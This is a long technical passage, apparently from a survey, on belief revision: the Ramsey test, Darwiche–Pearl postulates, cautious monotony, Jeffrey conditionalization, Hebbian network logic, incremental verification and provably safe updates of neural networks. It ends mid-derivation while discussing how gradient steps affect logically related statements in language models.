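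Lindström, in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, illustrates the theorem with the weather in two Swedish cities. Imagine someone who has no opinion about either. Let G be their beliefs after learning that it is raining in Uppsala, H their beliefs after learning instead that it is snowing in Lund, and K their beliefs after learning both. Assume that K contains everything in G and everything in H. Let N be the sentence "it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund". The proof then runs as follows:

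1. N does not contradict G, which leaves the weather in Lund open. By preservation, G\*N still contains "it is raining in Uppsala".
2. By the Ramsey test, G contains "if N, it is raining in Uppsala".
3. By the same reasoning, H contains "if N, it is snowing in Lund".
4. K contains everything in G and H, so it contains both conditionals.
5. By the Ramsey test again, K\*N contains both "it is raining in Uppsala" and "it is snowing in Lund".
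6. By success, K\*N also contains N, which denies that both are true. So K\*N is inconsistent, although N is not self-contradictory, and this violates the consistency postulate.

A system avoids the contradiction only if it has no three sets of beliefs related like G, H and K, and such a system is too simple to be interesting.

The argument departs from common sense at step 4. On hearing N, someone who has learned only about the rain would conclude that it is not snowing in Lund. Someone who has learned about both the rain and the snow would have to doubt one of the two reports, possibly the one about rain. So it is reasonable to accept "if N, it is raining in Uppsala" in G but not necessarily in K, although the person has only gained factual beliefs between G and K.

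The theorem rules out the quite natural demand that a reasoner keep all its conditional beliefs as long as the news contradicts nothing it believes. It does not show that inferential stability is impossible, because inferential stability is a weaker demand that covers only valid rules. N does not imply that it is raining in Uppsala. Someone infers the rain from N only because they already believe it is raining and N gives them no reason to stop.

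### What people give up in response

Gärdenfors concluded that we must give up either the Ramsey test or preservation. In 1986, Rott rejected the test as a criterion for conditionals. Levi kept the test but denied that conditionals are true or false. On his view, conditionals do not belong in K, so preservation applies only to factual beliefs and step 4 fails. Lindström objects that Levi's version of the test gives no way to evaluate a conditional inside another conditional.

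Lindström proposes that a conditional sentence expresses different propositions for people with different beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French, but not where Verdi came from, can truly say "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian would say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. Similarly, "if N, it is raining in Uppsala" may express one proposition in G and another in K. In that case, a reasoner can keep the proposition it expresses in G without accepting the sentence in K. Lindström proves that the Ramsey test and preservation are compatible on this reading.

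Leitgeb also rejects Gärdenfors's dilemma. On Leitgeb's account, conditionals have only the role in inference that the Ramsey test gives them and do not describe anything. Both the test and preservation then follow from natural postulates. None of these answers is generally accepted, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet constructed an AGM-style operation that is generally recognized as handling conditionals adequately.

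The last three answers all allow a reasoner to lose a conditional belief while keeping all its factual beliefs. For a reasoner that has to act, this matters more than the choice between them. In Lindström's example, someone believes that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand, and then learns that termites have infested the tree. The news contradicts none of their factual beliefs, but they would be wise to drop the conditional.

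### Revising more than once

AGM also does not specify how to revise beliefs a second time. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, imagines Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday and be sunny on Wednesday, and that weather forecasts are always right. On Monday she hears that rain is forecast for both days. She trusts forecasts more than her hunch about Wednesday, so she gives up the hunch. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right, and AGM gives her no way to choose. Her original ranking of beliefs determined how to revise them on Monday, but AGM does not specify what her ranking should be after that revision.

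*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) argued that AGM is therefore too weak to preserve conditional beliefs rationally, and proposed four more postulates. In the table, K stands for the reasoner's whole state, including its ranking, and "=" means that two states contain the same beliefs. A 1994 version of the postulates conflicted with AGM because it did not distinguish the reasoner's state from its set of beliefs.

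| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q | Learning p first makes no difference if q implies p anyway |
| C2 | If q implies not-p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q | Learning p first makes no difference if q then contradicts it |
| C3 | If K\*q contains p, then (K\*p)\*q contains p | If q would have led the reasoner to accept p, it still does after the reasoner has learned p |
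| C4 | If K\*q does not contain not-p, then (K\*p)\*q does not contain not-p | If q would not have led the reasoner to reject p, it still does not after the reasoner has learned p |

Under the Ramsey test, one can read C1 and C2 as rules about conditionals. When the reasoner learns p, it keeps every conditional whose "if" part settles whether p is true, and it gains no new conditionals of that sort. Under C3, a reasoner that learns p keeps the conditional "if q then p".

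Possible worlds make the postulates easier to picture. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in as much detail as the example needs. The reasoner ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. After learning p, it believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where p holds. The four postulates restrict how learning p may change the ranking. Worlds where p holds keep their order among themselves (C1), and so do worlds where p is false (C2). If a world where p holds was more plausible than a world where p is false, it stays more plausible (C3), and if it was at least as plausible, it stays at least as plausible (C4).

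### A red animal that is not a bird

Jin and Thielscher discuss an example of Darwiche and Pearl's. Someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. When it comes closer, they see it is red. Then an expert examines it and says it is some kind of mammal, not a bird. Surely they should still believe it is red, because its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

The table shows one way to fill in the ranking, with 0 for the most plausible worlds, and two ways to revise it after seeing the colour.

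| World | Before seeing the colour | After moving all red worlds to the front | After moving only the most plausible red world to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of another colour | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red animal, not a bird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Animal of another colour, not a bird | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both changes satisfy all four postulates. For instance, both preserve the conditional "if it is not red, it is a bird", because the bird of another colour remains more plausible than the non-bird of another colour.

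The two methods give different results when the expert says it is not a bird. If all the red worlds moved to the front, the most plausible non-bird world is red, so the observer still believes it is red. If only one red world moved, the red and non-red non-bird worlds are equally plausible, so the observer no longer has an opinion about the colour. Craig Boutilier proposed the second method, called natural revision, because it changes the ranking as little as AGM allows. It preserves so many old conditionals that the observer never acquires the new one needed here, "if it is not a bird, it is still red".

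Jin and Thielscher therefore add an independence postulate: if K\*q does not contain not-p, then (K\*p)\*q contains p. In other words, if learning q would not have made the reasoner reject p before it learned p, learning q afterwards should not make it give up p. This rules out natural revision. Huber agrees with the aim but considers an independence requirement of Jin and Thielscher's too strong, because it treats too many beliefs as independent of each other. Lexicographic revision, which moves every red world to the front, is the opposite extreme from natural revision. Jin and Thielscher consider it suitable only for someone who has full confidence in the new evidence.

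### When a link is safe

Suppose the reasoner accepts "if p then q" and then learns some news e. If K\*p does not contain not-e, then AGM, C1 and C3 together imply that the reasoner still accepts "if p then q".

To see why, take the most plausible p-worlds before the news. All of them are q-worlds, and e is true in at least one of them, w. Any p-world that was less plausible than w stays less plausible than w, by C1 if e is true in it and by C3 if e is false in it. So the most plausible p-worlds after the news were all among the most plausible ones before, and q is true in all of them.

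For the delivery program, let p be "the parcel left Lyon on Monday" and q "it will arrive on Wednesday". Supposing p gives the program no reason to believe that the returns policy will stay the same, so news of a different policy cannot make it drop the inference from p to q. But supposing p leads it to assume that the depot is open. News of a strike contradicts that assumption, so the program may drop the inference. The theorem about the weather fits the same pattern. The person who believes it is raining and supposes N concludes that it is not snowing in Lund, and the report of snow then contradicts that conclusion.

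However, the guarantee does not cover every irrelevant piece of news. Suppose the program believes the customer is called Dupont, then learns that the name is Durand. It would have believed "Dupont" on supposing that the parcel left Lyon, so the news contradicts something in K\*p. If the ranking places Durand's parcel arriving on Wednesday level with its arriving on Thursday, the program can no longer infer the delivery date after correcting the name. C1 to C4 allow such a ranking.

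Rohit Parikh proposed the axiom that if a reasoner's beliefs divide into two parts that share no vocabulary, news about one part should not change the other. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates are "in a strong sense" inconsistent with this axiom. Anyone who wants to protect both conditionals and unrelated beliefs therefore has to weaken either the postulates or the axiom.

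### Objections to the four postulates

Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, call C1, C3 and C4 fairly uncontroversial, and the guarantee above relies on two of these. Most of the criticism concerns C2. In a counterexample by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, someone knows nothing about the state of a circuit that contains an adder and a multiplier. They learn that both components work, and then that the multiplier does not. It seems obvious that they should still believe the adder works. But "the multiplier does not work" contradicts "both work", so C2 requires them to believe exactly what they would have believed after hearing only the second report, which would have left them with no opinion about the adder.

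C2 makes the reasoner too stable here. It stops the reasoner from gaining the conditional "if the multiplier is broken, the adder still works", which the reasoner should learn from the first report.

James Delgrande and Yi Jin answer that we should model the first report as two pieces of information, not as a single sentence joined by "and". The second report contradicts only one of them, so a suitable rule for learning several things at once can preserve the belief about the adder. Chandler and Booth find this plausible. Others prefer to replace C2 with a weaker rule, which requires only that learning not-p and then p leave the same beliefs as learning p alone.

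Dropping C2 altogether would remove the only one of the four postulates that limits how many factual beliefs a reasoner may discard, since Jin and Thielscher show that amnesic revision satisfies C1, C3 and C4. Suppose the program believes that the parcel left Lyon, hears that the customer is called Dupont, and then hears that the name is wrong. An amnesic program would forget about Lyon on the second report, but C2 requires it to believe whatever it would have believed after hearing only that report. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) finds a similar failure of C2 in a version of the theory for several agents with beliefs about one another.

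Stalnaker (2008), in *Iterated Belief Revision*, doubts that rules this abstract can settle such cases. The right response to conflicting reports depends on what the reasoner knows about their sources, and Stalnaker argues that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing that knowledge. In the circuit example, a mistake about the multiplier is a reason to doubt the adder if one careless engineer vouched for both, but not if a different engineer tested each component.

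The theory also assumes that the world does not change while the reasoner learns about it. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they hear that there is a book on it, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they hear instead that somebody has since put a book there, they should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been on the table. Researchers call the second case updating and have separate rules for it. Much of what a delivery program learns calls for updating, since parcels move and depots close.

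Despite these objections, researchers still use the postulates. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), for example, models machine learning as repeated revision.

### Cautious monotony

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this monotony. Defeasible reasoning cannot have this property, because news such as the strike in Lyon must be able to cancel a conclusion.

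Cautious monotony is a weaker rule that covers only extra premises that the reasoner has already inferred. If K\*p contains both q and r, then K\*(p and q) should contain r. Suppose the program infers from the Lyon departure that the parcel will come on Wednesday and that the driver will need space for it. If it then adds the arrival date to its premises, it should still conclude that the driver will need space.

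Ranking worlds by plausibility guarantees that a reasoner who concludes q from p keeps its other conclusions when it adds q to p. If q is true in all the most plausible p-worlds, those worlds are also the most plausible worlds in which p and q are both true, so the same conclusions hold in them. AGM reasoners obey a stronger rule, under which they keep the conclusions they drew from p when they add any q that K\*p does not reject.

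Programs that reason with default rules can break cautious monotony. Suppose a program assumes that a parcel is in the van unless it believes that the parcel is in the depot. From this it infers that the parcel is in the van or the depot. It has one further rule: if a parcel is in the van or the depot, and the program does not believe that the parcel is in the van, it assumes that the parcel is in the depot. The only outcome that fits all these rules is that the parcel is in the van. But if someone adds "the parcel is in the van or the depot" as a premise, the program can equally well believe that the parcel is in the depot, because the premise now holds without the assumption that the parcel is in the van. Adding a conclusion the program had already drawn therefore leaves it uncertain where the parcel is.

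Rules that accept whatever is probable enough can also break it, though only slightly. Suppose a program accepts anything with a probability of at least 90%. Of 100 parcels from Lyon, 90 arrive on Wednesday and 90 need a large van, but only 80 do both. Given that a parcel is from Lyon, the program concludes that it will arrive on Wednesday and that it needs a large van. But only 80 of the 90 Wednesday parcels, or about 89%, need a large van, so if the program adds the Wednesday arrival to its premises, it can no longer conclude that the parcel needs one.

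Even where cautious monotony holds, treating a conclusion as new evidence can make a reasoner lose conditional beliefs. Suppose the program believes that the parcel left Lyon and will arrive on Wednesday, and that if it did not leave Lyon, it will not arrive on Wednesday. The program then receives "the parcel will arrive on Wednesday" as new evidence and revises lexicographically, making every world with a Wednesday arrival more plausible than every world without one. Its factual beliefs stay the same. But if it later learns that the parcel left Lille, it will conclude that the parcel will still arrive on Wednesday. Natural revision avoids this because it changes nothing when the program already believes the new evidence.

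### When beliefs come in degrees

Conditionalization updates degrees of belief by setting P₁(·) = P₀(· | E). Friedman and Halpern explain in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* that this change is minimal in that it gives the evidence E probability 1 and preserves the relative probabilities of all events consistent with E. Darwiche and Pearl justify their postulates by comparison with a qualitative version of this rule.

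Conditionalization needs evidence that is certain, and evidence often isn't. Richard Jeffrey generalized the rule to experiences that only make p more or less probable. Jeffrey's rule applies when the experience affects other beliefs only by way of p, and its central condition, rigidity, is that the probabilities given p and given not-p stay the same:

P₁(q | p) = P₀(q | p) and P₁(q | not-p) = P₀(q | not-p).

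The new probability of q is then

P₁(q) = P₀(q | p) × P₁(p) + P₀(q | not-p) × P₁(not-p).

Suppose a parcel for a remote village has a smudged label. Let p be "it left Lyon" and q "it will arrive on Wednesday", with P(q | p) = 0.9 and P(q | not-p) = 0.2. At first the program gives p a probability of 0.5, so the probability of q is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. A better photograph of the label then raises the probability of p to 0.8. The photograph gives no information about how long parcels take, so both conditional probabilities stay the same, and the probability of q rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

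Rigidity is the counterpart of C1 and C2, which keep the order among the p-worlds and among the not-p-worlds. It preserves links from p or from not-p, but not the link in the opposite direction. In the example, P(p | q), the probability that a parcel arriving on Wednesday came from Lyon, rises from 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, to 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.95. It should rise, because the photograph is evidence about where the parcel came from.

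Ranked worlds have an advantage over ordinary probabilities when a reasoner learns that something it was certain of is false. Once a reasoner has conditionalized on p, not-p has probability 0, and P(q | not-p) is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. A reasoner that was certain the parcel came from Lyon then has no guidance on what to believe if it turns out to be from Lille. A ranking still orders the not-p-worlds, so the reasoner can use that order to revise its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have used ideas from belief revision to extend conditionalization to this case.

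Rigidity is appropriate only when the evidence does not bear on the link between p and q. Suppose the 0.9 is an average over two possibilities. With probability 0.9 the carrier is running a normal service, and 95% of parcels from Lyon arrive on Wednesday. With probability 0.1 it is running a reduced service, and only 45% do. This gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. Now the carrier announces that the service is reduced, so P(q | p) should fall to 0.45. If the program still gives p a probability of 0.8 and P(q | not-p) is still 0.2, the probability of Wednesday falls from 0.76 to 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. If the program kept P(q | p) at 0.9, the probability would wrongly stay at 0.76.

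The more specific link, the probability of Wednesday given that the parcel left Lyon *and* that the service is reduced, is 0.45 both before and after the announcement. So when P(q | p) changes after an update, a tester has to ask whether the update carried information about the link and, if so, what P(q | p) would be after conditionalizing on that information. One test of model editing compares models with a Bayesian reasoner in this way.

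## Small neural networks whose learning can be analysed by logic

The postulates for belief revision don't apply directly to a neural network, because it has no list of sentences and no ranking of possible worlds. For a few kinds of small network, researchers can still prove what the network will infer after it learns something. Some translate the network into logic, while others prove that one chosen property still holds after the weights change.

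### Inference as spreading activity

*The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) studies networks whose units are either on or off. Activity starts at some input units and spreads forward. A unit switches on if the total weight of its connections from active units reaches a threshold. Weights can be negative, so one unit can keep another off.

In such a network, "typically, A are B" holds if activity that starts at the units for A eventually switches on the units for B. These conditionals are defeasible, because an extra input may activate a unit that suppresses B. Hannes Leitgeb proved in 2001 that they still obey cautious monotony, which means that if the activity would have reached certain units anyway, adding them to the input does not change the result.

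The network learns by Hebb's rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". Each example strengthens every connection between two active units by a fixed amount, called the learning rate. The network receives no feedback on whether its answer was right.

Here is a cut-down version of their main example. The input units are "bird", "black-and-white" and "orca", there are two intermediate units f and g, and the output unit is "flies". A penguin activates "bird" and "black-and-white", and an orca activates "black-and-white" and "orca". The threshold and the learning rate are both 1. The weights are:

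- from "bird" to f: 1
- from "black-and-white" to g: 0
- from "orca" to g: 3
- from f to "flies": 2
- from g to "flies": −2
- all others: 0

Showing the network one orca now activates "black-and-white", "orca" and g, so the weight from "black-and-white" to g rises from 0 to 1 and the weight from "orca" to g rises from 3 to 4.

| Input | Total reaching "flies" before | Flies? | Total reaching "flies" after | Flies? |
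|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Penguin | 2 | Yes | 2 − 2 = 0 | No |
| Orca | −2 | No | −2 | No |

After the update, the network still infers that birds typically fly, but no longer infers that penguins do. It also still infers that penguins are birds, and no amount of learning could change this, because the units for a penguin include the unit for a bird. In the original version, the weight from "black-and-white" to g starts at −2, and the network has to be shown an orca, a zebra and a panda before it stops inferring that penguins fly.

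Learning about the orca corrected the network's mistake about penguins, but only by luck, because orcas are no evidence about penguins. A magpie is also a black-and-white bird, so it activates the same two input units, and after learning about the orca the network no longer infers that magpies fly. This is link loss, since the network still classifies the magpie as a bird and has learned nothing that would justify withdrawing the conclusion.

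According to one theorem in the 2022 paper, a Hebbian update can only add to the units that activity reaches from any starting point, so the network would never lose a conditional. But the penguin example in the same paper is a counterexample, because activity from the penguin reaches "flies" before the update but not after it. Stronger connections can switch on a unit that suppresses another one.

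### Predicting what a network will infer

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss later found an exact description of what changes under a more drastic kind of learning. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* (2024), they repeat the update on the same example until further repetition makes no difference to what the network infers. In the small network above, their formula gives 13 repetitions, which raise the weight from "black-and-white" to g to 13.

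They write [φ]ψ for "after the network learns φ, ψ holds". To evaluate it, one updates the network on φ and checks ψ in the result. Their main theorem makes the updating unnecessary. Let Prop(B) be the set of units that activity from B switches on, and let Reach(B) be the set of units that B is connected to by any path, whatever the weights, including B itself. After the network has learned A, activity from B switches on exactly

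Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))),

where Prop and Reach refer to the network *before* learning. To predict what it will infer about penguins after learning about orcas, one proceeds as follows:

1. List the units that an orca activates: "black-and-white", "orca" and g.
2. Find the ones that a penguin activates too. Only "black-and-white" is on both lists.
3. From the orca's list, pick out every unit that a path from "black-and-white" leads to. This gives "black-and-white" itself and g.
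4. Add these to the penguin's input and run the old network. With g switched on, the total reaching "flies" is 0, so the updated network will not infer that penguins fly.

If A and B activate no units in common, learning A does not affect any inference from B. For example, learning "birds typically fly" did not affect inferences about orcas, because a bird activates "bird", f and "flies", and an orca activates none of them. This guarantee is of little use in a network where most units help process most inputs.

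The reduction axioms express the same result in logical notation. T stands for "typically", and K for a kind of knowledge that depends only on which units are connected.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [φ]p ↔ p | Learning does not change which units stand for a basic property p |
| [φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[φ]ψ | "Not ψ" holds after learning exactly when "ψ after learning" does not |
| [φ](ψ ∧ ρ) ↔ [φ]ψ ∧ [φ]ρ | One can check the two halves of an "and" separately |
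| [φ]Kψ ↔ K[φ]ψ | Learning changes the strength of connections but not which ones exist |
| [φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ))) | What is typical after learning depends on what was typical and connected before |

The axioms move [φ] further inside a formula until it stands only in front of basic properties, where the first axiom removes it. Any statement about the network after learning is therefore equivalent to a statement about the network before learning. Schultz Kisby and colleagues checked the proofs of the theorem and its main lemmas with the proof assistant Lean.

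The notation can also express inferential stability for a single inference and a single lesson. The formula (Tψ → ρ) ∧ [φ](Tψ → ρ) means that the network classifies ψ as ρ and still does after learning φ. Ideally, an engineer could list such requirements and construct a network that meets them. Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove that this is possible for any consistent list, provided it is possible for consistent lists that don't mention learning. They leave open whether that condition holds.

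*Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* illustrates the need for such requirements with an example captioned "Learning wrecks the model!" The network at first correctly infers that birds typically fly, but not that penguins do. After it repeatedly sees puffins, which resemble penguins, it infers that penguins fly. The network has gained a false link rather than lost one.

The theorem covers only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in all later layers, and only learning carried to completion. For example, it would give the wrong result for the original network after it has learned from a single orca, because the penguin inference still holds at that point. The researchers list single updates and backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, as open problems.

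### Training as a sequence of belief sets

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) analyses networks trained by backpropagation, but only through their outputs. The inputs are all 0 or 1, and a threshold turns the output into 0 or 1. The weights can be any numbers.

Each combination of inputs counts as a possible world. With three inputs a, b and c, the combination (1, 0, 1) is the world where a and c are true and b is false. The network's belief set contains every sentence that is true in all the worlds for which the network outputs 1. As training changes the outputs, the belief set changes too.

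In one experiment, Aravanis trained a network with 100 intermediate units to output 1 if at least two of its three inputs were 1. Its outputs went through four stages.

| Stage | Inputs with output 0 | Belief set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Logical truths only | 50% |
| 2 | 000 | "a or b or c" and its consequences | 62.5% |
| 3 | 000, 001 | "a or b" and its consequences | 75% |
| 4 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | "At least two of a, b and c" and its consequences | 100% |

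Each belief set contains the one before, so no inference is lost. But this depends on how one labels the output. If 1 had meant "fewer than two", the network would have lost beliefs at every stage of the same training run. The belief set summarises when the network outputs 1, and it may not correspond to anything the network uses as a premise.

Aravanis had already proved that any single training step can be described as an amnesic revision followed by a contraction. An amnesic revision keeps only the new information and its consequences when that information contradicts the old beliefs, and a contraction gives up a belief without adding a new one. The new theorem instead uses lexicographic revision, which satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, and a matching form of contraction, which satisfies the counterparts of those postulates for contraction. It adds the condition that, as training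 goes on, the set of inputs on which the network differs from any later stage may shrink but not gain new members. For outputs of 0 and 1, this means that the answer to each input changes at most once during training.

The theorem describes training after the fact and does not constrain it. Its proof constructs the "news" at each step by comparing the old belief set with the new one, and does not use backpropagation. Any sequence of belief sets that met the condition would fit equally well, even a randomly generated one. Aravanis writes that the condition is "not guaranteed by design" but often holds in practice. The evidence is the experiment above and a second one, in which a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images of 100 pixels each. A black-and-white image of that size can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, too many to check the condition on all of them.

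Even when the condition holds, the network can lose inferences. Suppose it outputs 1 only in worlds where "if a then b" is true, and one training step makes it also output 1 in a single world where a is true and b is false. Its belief set then no longer contains "if a then b".

One could constrain learning by building the learner out of revision rules. Aravanis cites Schwind and colleagues, who did this for yes-or-no classification and found their system competitive with standard methods. But a rule that preserves too much can prevent learning. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showed that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can eventually find the truth in every problem where any method can, while natural revision fails on some of them.

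### Proving the same property again

Engineers who verify neural networks choose a set of inputs and a property of the output, then try to prove from the network's weights that every input in the set leads to an output with that property. For example, they might prove that a network will still classify a certain image as a "3" after any change of up to 2% to each pixel. This is an inference from "the input is in this set" to "the answer is 3", and the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

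Verifiers commonly use a method called branch and bound. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The verifier calculates a rough lower bound for the quantity that has to stay above zero. If the bound isn't above zero, the verifier picks a ReLU and considers positive and negative totals separately, which gives tighter bounds. It continues splitting, building a tree of cases, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

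A proof of this kind is valid only for the weights it was calculated with, so even a small update requires a new one. Incremental verification uses the old proof to find the new one faster. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN, which starts from the old proof's tree of splits and removes those that helped little. It then recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the new proof doesn't rely on the property having survived the update. In the paper's small worked example, proving the property for the updated network takes nine bound calculations from scratch, five with the old tree and three with the trimmed one.

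Ugare and colleagues tested networks with between 300 and 9,508 units, mostly after rounding their weights to save memory. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the best case, it took under 2 seconds instead of 76.

IVAN's speed advantage depends on the update being small. With every weight changed at random by up to 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five image networks. At 10%, it was slower than starting from scratch on four of them, because the old tree no longer suited the new network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar limit for another method of reusing proofs.

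Ugare and colleagues prove that small enough changes to the last layer alone keep the property safe, whatever the network is learning. Let m be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, s the largest signal that could reach the last layer, and c the size of the vector that defines the property. The old tree still proves the property if the total change in the weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most m / (c × s). With a margin of 3, a largest signal of 10 and c = 1, any change up to 0.3 is safe.

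More recent work is mainly about finding better ways to reuse results. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that considers how likely each branch is to contain a counterexample when deciding which parts of the old tree to visit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out, so that it doesn't have to explore them again in later queries.

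### Changing weights without losing the property

Verification can reveal that an update has broken a property but does not restore it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method that changes the weights of a single layer so that a finite list of inputs produces the required outputs. Changing these weights would normally switch some ReLUs on or off, making the effect hard to calculate. The method therefore uses the original network to decide which units are on and changes only a second copy, which computes the values. The outputs then depend linearly on the changed weights, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the smallest change that works. If no change works, the method proves that the layer cannot be repaired in this way.

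The guarantee covers the listed inputs. A repair might fix the penguin and break the magpie, unless somebody puts the magpie on the list.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) show how to guarantee, before a network is updated, that it will still meet a given requirement afterwards. They give each weight a range and prove that the network meets the requirement for every combination of weights within those ranges. If training later pushes a weight outside its range, they move it back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee therefore holds for any new data and any training method. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration allows planned updates to medical AI only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe.

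The proof works by calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 1 and 2 through weights in the ranges 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.4 to 0.6. Its total must lie between 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3. If the requirement is a total above 1.5, every update that keeps the weights within these ranges is safe. An optimisation procedure then makes the ranges as wide as it can without breaking the requirement.

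In their experiments, the network must keep a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. This is weaker than inferential stability, since the network may lose some correct answers as long as it keeps enough of them. They estimate accuracy from a sample, which adds a margin of error. By their formula, this margin is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

Protecting old knowledge can also make it harder for a network to learn new tasks. In one test on handwritten digits, the protected network reached an average accuracy of 20% on its second task. When the researchers used some data from the second task in advance to decide which weights to leave free, its average accuracy there rose to 73%. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to systems that learn by trial and error, again moving each weight back into a certified range after every update.

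### Why the guarantees do not reach large language models

The networks that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could protect as a whole had only two convolutional layers (a type common in image recognition) and one further layer. With ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, they trained only the last layer on later tasks. They also used frozen language models to turn each text into a list of numbers. The guarantee covered only a single layer added on top, which classified the texts as hate speech or not, or by sentiment.

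Depth is a problem because the calculated ranges become less accurate with every layer. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only each unit's range gives −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers, until nothing can be proved unless the early layers are allowed almost no change. Branch and bound avoids this inaccuracy by splitting the problem into cases, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually need to check only a tiny fraction of these, but large language models have billions of weights.

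Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to state the property. "Every image within 2% of this one" is easy to express as ranges of numbers, but "every text that implies that the parcel left Lyon" is much harder. The logical approach has a form of the same difficulty because it assumes that we know which units stand for "bird" and "flies". Kisby and colleagues call this a major unresolved empirical issue and note that an update can change what the units stand for.

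Some proofs about whole language models exist, but they concern the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that keep learning after release without changing the file their developers distributed. It divides the case for this into eight claims and gives a mathematical proof of one, that training cannot move the weights outside a fixed set. Six others, including those about how much the models learn and forget, rest on measurements, and the eighth is still open.

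## What a single gradient step does to related statements

Proofs about whole networks work only for small ones, but even in a large language model one can analyse a very small change to the weights. Training consists of many such changes, called gradient steps. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask whether a step that teaches a model one statement also teaches it the statement's logical consequences. The belief that it does, which they call the linear propagation assumption, is mostly implicit, but they find it in model-editing methods that treat a layer of the network as a linear memory, and in methods for making a model unlearn something.

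Suppose a model accepts "the parcel left Lyon" and therefore rejects "the parcel did not leave Lyon". If a training step makes it more confident of both statements, it may end up accepting both. It then no longer infers from the first statement that the second is false, although that inference is valid by logic alone.

### The first-order formula

Each statement needs a score. For "The capital of France is Paris", this could be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Paris" after the other words. The gradient of the score is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and each number is the rate at which the score rises as that weight increases. Write φ_q for the gradient of q's score and Δθ for the list of changes to the weights. For a small update,

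change in the score of q ≈ ⟨φ_q, Δθ⟩.

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If a model has only two weights and φ_q is (3, 1), raising the first weight by 0.02 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the score by 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. The score rises fastest along the gradient, so a plain training step on q adds a small multiple of φ_q to the weights.

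Chang and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion weights. For each of 100 facts, they moved the weights of one layer along the gradient and compared the actual change in the score with the predicted one. For steps of length 0.001 or less, the two agreed almost perfectly. At 0.01, the actual changes were about 89% of the predicted ones. At 0.1, they were about 21%, and the formula was of little use for predicting which facts would change most.

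### What logic would require of the gradients

Suppose that every small update should lower the negation of q by as much as it raises q. By the formula, ⟨φ_q + φ_not-q, Δθ⟩ must then be 0 for every Δθ. One possible Δθ is φ_q + φ_not-q itself. The inner product of a list with itself is the sum of its squared entries, which is 0 only if every entry is 0. So the two gradients must be exact opposites:

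φ_not-q = −φ_q.

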